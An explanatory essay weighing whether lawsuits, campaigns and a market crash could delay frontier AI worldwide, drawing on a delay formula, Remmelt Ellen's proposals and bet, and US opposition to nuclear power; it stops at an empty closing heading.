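# Can pressure on frontier AI developers slow AI while others keep racing?

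## What it means to lengthen AI timelines

An AI timeline is the expected time until AI systems reach a stated level of capability, such as being able to do most of the work that people now do at a computer. Lengthening a timeline means delaying when AI reaches that level. Some people want to do this because they think AI more capable than its makers could cause enormous harm, up to human extinction, if it arrives before anyone knows how to control it. They want the extra time for safety research and for passing laws.

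One way to try to lengthen AI timelines is to put pressure on the companies at the front. Suppose a lawsuit stops the leading one from training new models for six months. If nobody else is close, powerful AI arrives six months later. But if a rival was four weeks behind, the rival gets there first, and powerful AI arrives only four weeks later than it would have without the lawsuit.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its day. Adversarial pressure is lawful action that imposes costs or delays on such a company against its wishes: lawsuits, permit refusals, investigations, campaigns, and binding rules. The term excludes sabotage and threats. Here, a vulnerability means something a developer depends on and outsiders can restrict, rather than a flaw in its software. A less controllable actor is a developer or state that the pressure cannot reach,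 such as a Chinese company when the pressure comes from a US court. This label depends on who is applying the pressure, since the same company may be very easy for Beijing to control.

### What a developer depends on

A frontier developer needs chips, power and sites for data centers, training data, capital, staff, and permission to sell what it makes. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, described its dependence on these things in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its advanced chips come largely from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026), and it relies on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing, although they sell competing models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports computing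 contracts of at least $110 billion with Amazon up to 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts all such commitments at roughly $800 billion, while the company has raised $141 billion. Much of that cost is fixed while revenue rises and falls with use, so slower growth could leave Anthropic short of cash.

The filing also covers disputes over the copyright in training data. The Greek outlet Newsbeast, in *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* (2026), highlights two further warnings from it, that better organised opposition to data centers could make computing power harder to secure and that visa decisions could affect employees. Permission to sell is also a current issue. In late June the US Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on two of the company's models.

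None of this shows how much effect any one kind of pressure would have. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, but companies about to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026). Who else a restriction affects matters more for timelines. A copyright suit binds the company being sued, while a local ban on data centers binds everyone who wanted to build there, and an interruption at TSMC would delay developers in many countries at once.

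### Company delay and world delay

Company delay is how much later a developer under pressure reaches a given capability, and world delay is how much later anyone reaches it. A short calculation relates the two.

Say that pressure sets the pressed developers back by *d* months. The nearest developer that the pressure does not reach was going to arrive *g* months after them, so *g* is their lead. The follower's date can then move in either direction. It moves back by *s* months if the follower has less to copy, because followers read the leaders' papers and practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It moves forward by *a* months if the follower speeds up in response, perhaps with customers or engineers that the pressed developers have lost. Counting from the date on which the capability would otherwise have appeared, the pressed developers arrive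 at month *d* and the follower at month *g* + *s* − *a*. The world gets the capability from whichever comes first:

**world delay = min(*d*, *g* + *s* − *a*)**

where "min" means the smaller of the two.

Suppose a court stops company A for six months, and company B, which is not part of the suit, is one month behind. If A's trouble neither helps nor hurts B, the world delay is min(6, 1), or one month. But B probably gains something. If A's customers and some of its staff move to B and save it half a month, the world delay falls to half a month, and a second lawsuit that stops A for another year adds no further delay. If B instead gains a month and a half, powerful AI arrives half a month earlier than it would have without the lawsuit.

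Now suppose that a country holds back all its developers for 24 months, while the best developer elsewhere is six months behind. With *s* and *a* at zero, the world delay is six months. Suppose instead that the follower had relied on copying the leaders' work and needs eight extra months to make the same discoveries itself, but its government responds to the opportunity with funding that saves it three months. The world delay is then min(24, 6 + 8 − 3), or 11 months. The country has held back its developers for two years, and a foreign developer leads for the last 13 months of that period. If the country had stopped for only three months, the world delay would also have been three months, because the follower could not have caught up in time. Each month of pressure therefore delays AI by a month until the follower can overtake, and after that, more pressure affects only who is ahead. For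 American and Chinese developers, the size of the gap, *g*, is disputed.

The formula is crude. It treats four guesses as known numbers, and putting in averages can give the wrong answer. If the lead is equally likely to be zero or twelve months, the average lead is six, which suggests that a six-month stoppage would delay AI by six months. The delay would actually be either zero or six months, so three on average. The formula also treats *d* as a net figure, although a company that must stop training can keep buying chips and designing its next model, and may make up part of the loss afterwards. *s* and *a* will tend to grow with the length of the stoppage. The follower might also slow down instead of racing, either in response to the leaders' halt or because it comes under similar pressure at home. It would then no longer be an unpressed developer, and the cap on the delay would no longer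 apply.

The formula also doesn't account for when a delay happens. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, three writers on AI safety, argued in 2022 that time close to the arrival of powerful AI is worth much more than time now, because researchers will then have near-final systems to study and AI assistants to help them. They thought it plausible that a year of safety research with such assistants would be worth five to ten ordinary years. If that is even roughly right, a lawsuit that delays a company by six months today achieves much less than a rule that delays it by six months near the end, though *d* is the same in both cases.

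### The idea in 2022

A handful of posts in 2022 made the case for delay as a goal in its own right. *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like* (lc, 2022), written under a pen name, appeared that April on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who worry about AI write. It starts from Israel's policy towards Iran's nuclear program. Israel does not rely on its missile defences. It also gets allies to impose sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to persuade scientists to defect. Its strategists would not be swayed by the argument that Iran will get the bomb eventually, since every day without one is a gain. Many of the forum's readers thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) was a worse prospect than an Iranian bomb, and some had little hope for safety research, so lc asked why they put so little work into delay.

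lc recommended trying to talk the leading researchers out of it, which is much milder than the analogy suggests. lc had tried this with EleutherAI, a nonprofit collective that released large language models to the public. After an hour or so of polite argument, some members conceded that publishing a particular technique had been a mistake. lc did not know whether the conversation helped in the long run, but suspected that it did. This is weak evidence, since most of the people involved already agreed about the danger.

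One commenter raised an objection that people have made ever since, that the researchers who listen will be the careful ones and the rest will carry on. Another thought that plenty of other laboratories would hire the staff if DeepMind and OpenAI closed. lc answered that very few organisations were really advancing the frontier, which amounts to a claim that *g* is large. But lc accepted that delaying tactics would probably fail once it was common knowledge that somewhere between one and ten billion dollars would buy AGI. Events since then support both sides. Far more companies know broadly how to train a frontier model than did in 2022, but the cost has risen so much that Anthropic's Amazon contract alone is eleven times lc's upper figure, and few followers can spend on that scale.

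In November, the three writers who had argued for the value of late time followed up with a list of methods. *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022) proposed direct outreach to AGI researchers, demonstrations of models misbehaving, published attacks on weak safety plans, events to bring rival laboratories together, and common safety standards. Almost none of these methods were adversarial. The writers hoped to persuade developers, and they expected persuaded developers to publish less, which would have slowed followers as well. In a small-scale example of *s*, they noted that PaLM, a large language model of the time, was 15 percent faster because of a technique it would not have had if nobody had published it.

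They also addressed the race objection. Their best guess was that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and similar developers were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. They thought slowing a single leading laboratory made sense only if safety-conscious developers had a sizable lead, while measures that slowed the whole field were good more or less regardless. They acknowledged that slowing down could allow more time to find a solution but make it less likely that a careful developer would be the one to use it. Larsen considered this the strongest argument against the entire program.

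The most detailed criticism came from Rohin Shah, who worked on safety inside one of the laboratories. He thought that about half the items on the list would be harmful if done badly, as he expected they would be, and that the other half were excellent but best done by joining the laboratories' safety teams. He had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on AI safety, and only two had given one that he did not find clearly flawed. He therefore expected large-scale outreach to spread bad arguments, and he was unwilling to rely on a "mass delusion" that happened to slow things down. This is a serious objection to persuasion but a weaker one to pressure, because a judge in a copyright case need not hold any view about extinction. Another researcher, Koen Holtman, denied that the laboratories were a choke point. He wrote that when one of them withheld a model, somebody else soon released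 an equally good one for anyone to use. If he was right, *g* was close to zero and no amount of pressure on single companies would have helped.

The fullest defence of slowing down was Grace (2022), *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published that December. Grace counted as slowing a lower general pace, a shift of effort towards safer kinds of AI, and a halt to particular kinds of work until someone could show that they were safe. Her main complaint was that people in her circle saw restraint as radical and unheard of, although societies often hold back valuable technologies. By her account, the US drug regulator barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Her other examples included nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and the genetic modification of food. She was particularly interested in human cloning,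 which countries have barely pursued despite having no explicit agreement to refrain. She also thought that economic incentives were weaker than people supposed. Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

She added that slowing a technology takes no great insight. Ill-informed regulations slow things down every day, usually by accident, and public distaste has slowed genetic engineering without much public understanding of it.

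Grace questioned whether the AI race is really a race. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build. A player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes ten from the other, so both always do better to build. She then supposed an even chance that everything is destroyed if either player builds, in which case each loses ten. Now each player does best by doing what the other does. If the other builds, a player expects to lose six by building and ten by holding back. If the other holds back, a player expects to lose one by building and nothing by holding back. In the terms of the formula, the follower might respond to a halt by halting too.

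With Grace's payoffs, the model becomes an ordinary arms race again once the players put the chance of catastrophe below 45 percent. The median researcher in the surveys she cites put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. Grace says she made up the payoffs, and assigning extinction a worse payoff would lower the threshold a lot. But the outcome would still depend on how dangerous the follower believes AI is, and pressure on the leader doesn't by itself change that belief.

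Grace also quoted the bluntest version of the opposing view, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk. If DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he wrote, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world "a year(?) later". On this view, the delay can last no longer than the leaders' head start, which Yudkowsky guessed was about a year. Grace answered that a year is worth having, because it contains eight billion person-years and governments and public opinion can change a good deal in that time. She suspected her opponents of treating every finite delay as zero. She also doubted that a year or two was the limit, since regulation and public distaste often hold technologies back for much longer. But her best examples are technologies such as human cloning, which nearly every country declined to pursue, so no follower was waiting to take the lead. They show that restraint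 can last when it is general, but not how long it lasts when only one side holds back.

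## Remmelt Ellen's proposal to restrict AI companies through lawsuits and a market crash

Remmelt Ellen proposed taking AI developers to court, whereas the writers of 2022 mostly hoped to persuade them to slow down. Ellen, who posts as Remmelt, has raised funds for AI Safety Camp, a program for people new to safety research. He published his plan in September 2023, during a debate week on pausing AI held by the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He says he no longer belongs to the movement, though he still posts on the forum.

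Some members had dismissed outside groups as allies because those groups did not aim to prevent extinction. Ellen answered that such groups were already acting. He was in touch with artists, data workers, journalists, veterans and climate researchers who were organising against AI companies for their own reasons. Many of them needed money, which people worried about extinction could provide.

### The coalition

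Ellen's plan relied on laws already in force. He thought developers broke laws on copyright, personal data and images of child abuse when they copied text and images from the web in bulk to train general models. He preferred enforcing those laws to hoping for new ones in a year or two. Artists had filed six class actions in the United States, where a prediction market gave a 24 percent chance that generative AI trained on scraped art would be illegal in 2027 because of copyright. He thought the case was stronger in the European Union, where nobody had yet sued. EU law allows some copying for data mining, but not where it conflicts with the normal exploitation of a work, and Ellen read that condition as ruling out what AI companies do.

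He wanted the copyright suits to become a template for other lawsuits. Underpaid or misled workers could sue under employment and whistleblowing law. People harmed by a product could use tort, false advertising and product safety law, and environmental law could limit pollution from data centers. Developers would then find it harder to get data, workers and computing power, and riskier to sell their products.

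Ellen preferred lawsuits to new safety rules because companies help write the rules, whereas a company that is sued can only try to win. OpenAI had lobbied against classifying its GPT models as high-risk, and Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company's own staff and board judge whether the danger was low enough to continue. A trial also concerns whether specific people were harmed, so artists and people worried about extinction can work together without agreeing on broader questions. Ellen based his approach on the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that sued one coal plant after another for whatever violations it could find.

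By August 2024 Ellen was also listing long-term aims that no existing law would support. *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?* proposes that a machine may learn only one job, and only with the workers' consent, and that it may process only the data people have selected for a defined use. Such rules would effectively ban general-purpose models.

A commenter on the 2023 post offered an analogy that Ellen loved. Suppose an environmental group wants to stop a coal plant, and local residents are suing because the plant lacks proper planning permission and will spoil their view. The residents don't care about carbon and would be satisfied if the plant went somewhere else, but the environmentalists would be foolish not to help them. Lawsuits delay the project and make it more expensive, good sites are hard to find, and the developer may give up. Similarly, artists who object to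 plagiarism might slow down AI.

The analogy works for delaying individual companies, but it is misleading about delaying powerful AI worldwide. Carbon emissions add up, so every plant that residents stop reduces the total unless other plants make up the power. The date of powerful AI depends on whichever developer builds it first, so stopping one of five equally advanced developers would barely change it. The commenter expected copyright enforcement to slow all companies at once, which would avoid this problem among companies subject to the same law. It wouldn't slow a Chinese developer training on the same books and pictures.

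Ellen was right that such allies exist. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post, makes the same argument using the example of residents fighting data centers over water and electricity bills, but concedes that none of them are protesting against AI in the abstract. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a London protest where people raised worries about jobs, children's safety and creative work as well as fears about the technology itself. One speaker, who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI.

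### Objections to the lawsuits

Some allies may also settle for concessions that don't slow AI. One critic in the 2023 thread argued that if AI companies paid artists royalties, or governments gave displaced workers an income, most of the coalition would be content while models kept getting more capable. He liked the existing lawsuits but wanted new money to go to a campaign for a worldwide moratorium.

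Ellen doubted that companies competing for profit would ever pay properly. He said artists want to be asked for consent as well as paid, and that those he spoke to wanted no large generative models reproducing their work, which is close to what the safety side wants. But a court may give artists less than they ask for, and a company can often buy consent. One participant, reacting to a technical paper, thought licensed textbooks might be enough to train a fairly good chatbot, though not one with ChatGPT's range. The richest developers could afford the most licences, so copyright law might cost them money without slowing them much.

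The same critic thought the courts were too slow. He offered to contribute if any case was likely to finish within six to twelve months, and expected OpenAI to drag out its appeals until the result no longer mattered. Ellen compared lawsuits with a treaty, the critic's preferred route. Countries took from 1946 to 1968 to agree on a nuclear non-proliferation treaty, even though people could see photographs of the explosions, while a lawsuit involves a handful of parties and an existing procedure. This is a good argument for suing rather than waiting for a treaty, but it does not show that either would be quick enough for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

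By March 2025 there were many more lawsuits to support, and Ellen linked to a map of 40 American copyright cases against AI companies. But that month he also listed "faltering" lawsuits among the forces protecting the industry, and complained that lawyers suing Meta had failed to make crucial arguments.

Another objection was that a lost case can set a precedent that makes later ones harder to win. A commenter thought this had happened to the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator, after it lost cases against technology companies. Ellen accepted this as a strong point. He wanted to prepare the European case more carefully than the artists suing over Stable Diffusion, an image generator, who had filed quickly and made technical mistakes, such as describing its pictures as mosaics. European courts are less bound by precedent, he wrote, but judges there still consider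 earlier decisions.

Others worried more about losing allies inside the companies. One commenter welcomed protests and demands for a moratorium, but thought nuisance lawsuits would convince sympathetic employees that the safety movement was acting in bad faith, and would probably achieve little. Ellen replied that years of good relations had helped the companies grow, and that a movement afraid of upsetting them had no leverage. He pointed to animal welfare groups, which draft binding commitments for companies and increase public pressure until the companies sign. The commenter then agreed that the old approach had failed, but still wanted to combine outside pressure with inside influence.

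A developer facing an environmental suit can comply with the law by switching from coal to nuclear or geothermal power and still train the same model, which would be just as dangerous. Ellen did not dispute this. He answered that data centers harm the environment in many other ways, which gives environmentalists a reason to sue but doesn't slow the developer once it has complied.

### Waiting for a crash

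In later posts, Ellen argued that AI companies could fight off restrictions while investors kept funding them, but would be much weaker if the money ran out. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (2024), posted that August, he compared the industry to internet companies before the dotcom crash of 2000. He wrote that no major AI laboratory was making a profit, users were tiring of chatbots, and the industry was spending over $600 billion a year for little revenue. He later added that OpenAI had lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion.

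Ellen gave an 80 percent chance that within five years investment in AI would fall sharply and stay down for at least three months, and that AI company shares would fall with it. His public estimate reached 90 percent in October 2024, then fell to 40 percent in February 2025, when he admitted that he had missed how quickly technology executives were gaining influence over the new US administration. By mid-March it was back at 70 percent. One of his reasons was that OpenAI had "basically failed to build something worth calling GPT-5", though the company released a model under that name five months later.

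Ellen planned to use a short period of weakness in the industry to get as many restrictions as possible into force. In October 2024 he named limits on computing power, bans on scraping, worker protections and product liability. He admitted that rules aimed specifically at artificial general intelligence would be harder to pass after a crash, because the public would no longer believe in it. He didn't mind, because he thought enough people disliked AI companies for other reasons. On Larsen's reasoning, delaying AI in 2025 would have been worth relatively little. The plan cleverly addresses this problem, because a limit on computing power passed during a crash that year could still bind companies after investment returned. This would require lawmakers to keep the limit once the industry had regained its lobbying power.

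Ellen made the argument most urgently in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (April 2025). He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year while cheaper models threatened to take their users. He expected that executives short of money would struggle to resist a coordinated campaign and that journalists would turn on them. But he thought AI safety groups were poorly prepared to take advantage of a crash. They had little experience of building coalitions, and they had spent years advising governments and companies on the assumption that AI would soon be powerful, a message people would ridicule in a slump. He preferred preparing for a crash to waiting for an AI disaster that might change public opinion, because many people could die in the disaster and models would by then be more capable.

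Ellen advised funding groups that were already campaigning. *Remmelt's Quick takes* (2024) lists, among others, PauseAI, which organises protests and lobbying; Foxglove, a legal nonprofit; and two artists' groups lobbying in the EU against scraping. It also lists Stop AI, which was barricading OpenAI and so went beyond lawful pressure. Ellen wanted donors to give without conditions, because any sign that they were steering the groups would confirm the suspicion that donors were using them.

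The researcher Seth Herd asked why Ellen had written a call to prepare without saying what anyone should do. Ellen promised that organisers who had led a large grassroots movement would provide a plan within a month. About seven months later, his series *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (Remmelt, 2025) still contained three posts, the last an appeal to mobilise quickly in case the crash came that year.

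Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, made the most damaging objection. He argued that AI companies can quickly cut spending on training and research, whereas the data centers that serve their users cost far more and take years to pay for themselves. In a slump, the cloud companies that own the data centers would suffer, computing power would become cheap, and AI companies might neither gain nor lose much overall. Ellen called this a solid point that he had forgotten, and added that a company could stop expensive training, sell its existing products at lower cost and wait for investors to return. He also worried that researchers freed from the pressure to release products would use the cheap chips to invent more efficient kinds of model. He concluded that a crash would not be enough without a movement to exploit it. If those researchers succeeded, a crash could even bring powerful AI sooner,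 much as a follower gains in the formula when a leader has a setback.

Other commenters doubted that the companies would be left to fail. Knight Lee expected Microsoft or another large company to buy OpenAI if it ran out of money, and thought people would keep using AI whatever happened to investors. Mitchell Porter noted that Google had plenty of its own money, that Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic, and that China's AI companies were either technology giants or backed by them. Karthik Tadepalli thought the US government would step in because of competition from China. Ellen said he would change his mind if the government offered support on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip manufacturing.

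Ellen replied to Lee that investment in the industry depends on stories about future returns, so the failure of one leading company would frighten investors away from the rest. Some non-activists share this view. Scott Galloway, a business academic and commentator, called OpenAI's collapse the most likely trigger for a crash, Fortune (2025) reported in November. He saw talk of a taxpayer bailout as a sign that the company had no workable plan to finance itself.

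Another problem with Ellen's proposal is that the competition that weakens American companies financially may also reduce how much slowing them would delay AI worldwide. He expected a crash partly because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offered models that were good enough for most users at a much lower price. If followers are close enough to take the leaders' customers, they may also be close enough to take the lead. This objection might not hold if the followers can charge less only because they copy the leaders, since halting the leaders would then slow the followers too.

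### The bet

In April 2025, Ellen offered a bet in which he would pay $3,125 if there was no market crash within a year and collect $25,000 if there was one (*Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, Remmelt, 2025). A reader asked why he was offering such poor odds if he thought a crash was likely. "Frankly, because I'd want to profit from it," he answered. He planned to give any winnings to organisers who could act quickly against the weakened AI companies.

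Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, took him up on better terms. Under *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), published in May, Ellen would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was. A crash meant that at least two of these three things had happened:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
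- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, earned less than $8.5 billion from data centers in any quarter from then until the end of 2026.

Ellen needed a better than one in six chance of winning to expect a profit. He put his chance at about one in four, for an expected profit of $2,500. Abramovitch put it at about 4 percent. Eleven days later Ellen lowered his estimate to one in eight, at which he expected to lose $1,250. He found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving while revenue was still growing, but he stood by the bet.

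One reader noticed that the bet's criteria did not match Ellen's beliefs. Ellen thought investment was most likely to collapse and subscriptions would mostly hold up, but the bet paid out only if revenue fell. OpenAI's revenue would have had to drop by more than half from its 2024 level. Ellen had wanted to measure investment, but Abramovitch was wary of changes caused by interest rates and tariffs, so they compromised on revenue thresholds.

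Ellen lost the bet long before its deadline. In early 2026, Lee Bousfield pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had each already passed the threshold for both years, so no later event could change the result. Nvidia alone would not have been enough to settle the bet. According to the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Abramovitch had concluded a month earlier that Ellen had lost. He asked for his money and offered to make a similar bet again.

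This is strong evidence against Ellen's expectation that customers would switch to cheaper models. It is weaker evidence about investment, which the bet didn't measure, and his forecast that investment will fall runs until August 2029.

### Revenue and dependence on investors in 2026

Little of what Ellen described in 2024 still holds, judging by the companies' own figures. Bousfield cites OpenAI's blog for a run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) of $20 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's blog gave a run rate of $1 billion in January 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026. Bousfield also cites a CNBC report that OpenAI's actual revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, three and a half times the 2024 figure Ellen used.

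He also cites two figures from the press rather than the companies. The Information, a technology news outlet, put OpenAI's run rate at $25 billion in February 2026. The LA Times put Anthropic's at $9 billion at the end of 2025, which would mean its run rate grew by more than half in about two months.

But a run rate doesn't measure losses, and a company can multiply its revenue while spending even more on computing. Ellen's claim that these companies depend on other people's money is still true. Anthropic's spending commitments are several times what it has raised, and it has to cover the difference with money from customers it doesn't yet have or from investors who could change their minds.

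When OpenAI was raising $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation in spring 2025, Ellen saw the valuation as a sign of a late-stage bubble that would most likely pop by 2027. He noted that the main backer, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, had to borrow to take part. Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public will test that forecast. A loss of confidence would now leave a much larger shortfall, in absolute terms, than it would have in 2024.

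A crash would hurt some developers far more than others. A commenter on Ellen's last post about a crash expected OpenAI to keep about $25 billion a year in revenue even in a bad slump. The commenter thought the main effect would be on the next generation of training systems, planned for 2027 and 2028, which might be smaller than the $150 billion systems that companies would otherwise aim to build. That would delay any company that has to borrow or sell shares to build such a system. Google could keep paying for its own from the profits of its other businesses, so unless it also chose to cut back, a crash would delay frontier AI only by the time Google needed to catch up.

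## Opposition to nuclear power in the United States

Opponents of nuclear power did much of what Ellen recommends for about two decades. From the late 1960s they contested reactors at licensing hearings, sued the regulator, and persuaded state and local officials not to cooperate, while France and later China kept building reactors.

The American nuclear industry did stop growing. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a paper for Congress's budget office, reports that in November 1978 the United States had 70 reactors operating and 90 under construction, and that utilities had ordered or sought permits for 43 more. New orders ended in 1978, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Between August 1980 and 1989, the NRC licensed just over 40 more reactors to run at full power. That implies utilities gave up on roughly 80 or 90 of the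 203 reactors in Ehrlich's count.

### Why delay is expensive

A utility pays for a nuclear plant years before the plant earns anything. Construction typically takes more than five years, compared with about two for a gas plant, and interest on the utility's loans compounds throughout, as the World Nuclear Association's *Financing Nuclear Energy* explains.

Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion at the start of each year for five years, at 10 percent interest. When it finishes the plant, it has spent $5 billion and owes about $6.7 billion. If opponents then keep the plant closed for three years, the debt grows to $8.9 billion, and the utility has to recover a third more money from the same plant. If the three-year delay had come before the utility borrowed anything, it would have added almost no interest, so opposition hurts a company most when it comes late.

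Ehrlich estimated that each month of delay to a large reactor cost $8.9 million before the construction permit and $10.6 million after it. The two figures are close because they also include inflation and the more expensive fuel that a utility burns while it waits. An 18-month delay added about 7 percent to the cost of the plant's electricity. This put nuclear power at a real disadvantage to coal, but it was hardly enough by itself to end the industry.

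### Calvert Cliffs

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and licensed nuclear power. A new law required every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its decisions from January 1970. The AEC took 11 months to issue rules for complying, and the rules required very little. Its hearing boards would ignore environmental questions unless somebody raised them, and radiation was the only one anyone could raise at hearings announced before March 1971. The AEC would also accept other agencies' assurances that a plant met their standards. If construction had already begun, the AEC would not consider changes to the plant until the owner applied to operate it.

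Environmentalists challenged these rules over a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. In July 1971 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with them on every point. Its ruling in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) required the AEC to weigh the costs and benefits of each plant itself, and held that delay and expense did not excuse it from doing so. The AEC decided not to appeal.

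Because the ruling covered unfinished plants as well as new ones, it affected most of the industry at once. At the start of 1972, 97 reactors were waiting for permits or licenses, and the AEC had issued no construction permit or full-power license for about a year. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, quotes these figures from the AEC's report and blames the case for a 17-month halt in licensing that ended in May 1972. But the halt must have begun about half a year before the ruling, so the ruling itself can account for at most ten months of it.

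The industry recovered quickly. The AEC and engineering firms had expected environmental reviews to add two years to each project, but by 1973 a review for a construction permit took less than ten months on average. By the end of that year, 199 reactors were operating, under construction or under contract. The court had required the AEC to consider environmental harm but left it free to approve the plants.

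An earlier fight, over the hot water that plants released into rivers and lakes, had ended in much the same way. Utilities resisted installing cooling equipment until they found that lawsuits, delays and bad publicity cost them more than the equipment would. They then built both the cooling towers and the reactors.

### Shoreham

On Long Island, New York, opponents stopped a plant altogether. The Long Island Lighting Company had planned to open a reactor at Shoreham by 1973 for $65 million to $75 million, according to Newsday. It then enlarged the plant and did not get a construction permit until 1973. As the rules changed, engineers had to keep adding equipment to a containment building that was already built and crowded, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham*. In 1983 the crankshaft of a backup diesel generator broke.

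In March 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but confusion over whether to evacuate led the NRC to require an emergency plan for the area within ten miles of every plant. The NRC expected utilities to draw up these plans with state and local officials, but it could not force them to take part. In 1983 Suffolk County's legislature voted 15 to 1 that the county could not be evacuated safely. Like the county, Governor Mario Cuomo's administration refused to join in the planning.

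LILCO finished the plant about a year later, tested it at up to 5 percent power, and never sold any electricity from it. In May 1988 the company agreed to tear it down. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that this was the first time anyone in the United States had scrapped a completed nuclear plant before it opened. A new agreement the following year called for the state to buy the $5.4 billion plant for one dollar (Los Angeles Times, *Cuomo and Utility Sign Agreement to Dismantle Long Island Reactor*, 1989). LILCO's customers had to pay most of the cost.

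Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, a plant just over the border in New Hampshire, and failed. In 1988 the NRC decided to assume that officials would do their best in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand, which let a utility write the emergency plan alone. Seabrook got its license. Shoreham got one too, six weeks after LILCO had agreed to hand the plant over, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*.

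Shoreham finally closed because LILCO was in financial trouble and New York had threatened to take the company over, not for lack of a license. The agreement allowed LILCO to stay in private hands. One opponent of the plant predicted in the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* that utilities all over the country would be "very mindful" of what had happened. But utilities had already gone a decade without ordering a reactor, so Shoreham cannot explain why they stopped.

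### How much the opponents caused

Studies from the 1970s found that opponents were directly responsible for a fairly small share of the delay. Ehrlich compared utilities' planned dates with the actual ones. Weak demand for electricity and trouble raising money delayed projects by more than a year on average. Safety and environmental questions at the NRC typically added six months, and formal and informal public participation added another six. Changing the licensing laws could not have prevented about two-thirds of the delay. An NRC document quotes William Doub, an AEC commissioner, as saying in 1973 that even if delays due to regulation doubled or tripled, they would still be well short of those due to construction and manufacturing.

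Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, studied 116 reactors whose owners applied for permits between 1966 and 1974. She found that opponents could not force major design changes at the hearings, but that some of them caused long delays, which raised the cost of a plant by up to 10 percent. The longest delays came when opponents challenged the AEC's rules on safety in an emergency, even though the hearing boards consistently refused to consider such challenges.

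These figures leave out the opponents' influence on the rules. In 1971 the AEC proposed to cut the radioactive releases it allowed by a factor of about 100, partly to weaken the appeal of its critics. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a count by the analyst Charles Komanoff in which the number of guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. But some new rules came from real scares, such as a 1975 fire at an Alabama plant that nearly disabled a reactor's safety equipment, and regulators would probably have tightened those rules even without protesters.

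Interest mattered less than the worked example suggests. According to the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 about $3,100, after adjusting for inflation. Three-quarters of the increase came from using more labor, materials and equipment, and the rest from interest and other costs that rise with time. Interest added relatively little partly because inflation exceeded interest rates in five of the years from 1971 to 1981, so utilities were repaying their loans in cheaper dollars. Slow projects used more labor and materials, but the agency warned that project length was a proxy for factors the agency could not measure, such as design changes, safety retrofits and unproductive labor. Management also mattered, since utilities that ran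 their own construction had lower costs.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made all of this worse. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. In its comparison, as reported by Pielke, American reactors under construction during the accident cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones at the median, and took 2.2 times as long to build. The accident can't explain all of the difference, because costs had already been rising for a decade and troubled projects were the most likely to be unfinished in 1979.

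The cost figures also leave out interest, which Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, consider a basic error. This omission matters here because it understates the cost of delay. They also accuse Lovering and colleagues of ignoring problems with the French data.

It seems most likely that opponents further weakened an industry that was already struggling. They had contested reactors for years while utilities kept ordering them, and the orders stopped once demand for electricity had slowed and money was short. The accident then made it much harder for the industry to recover.

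### France and China

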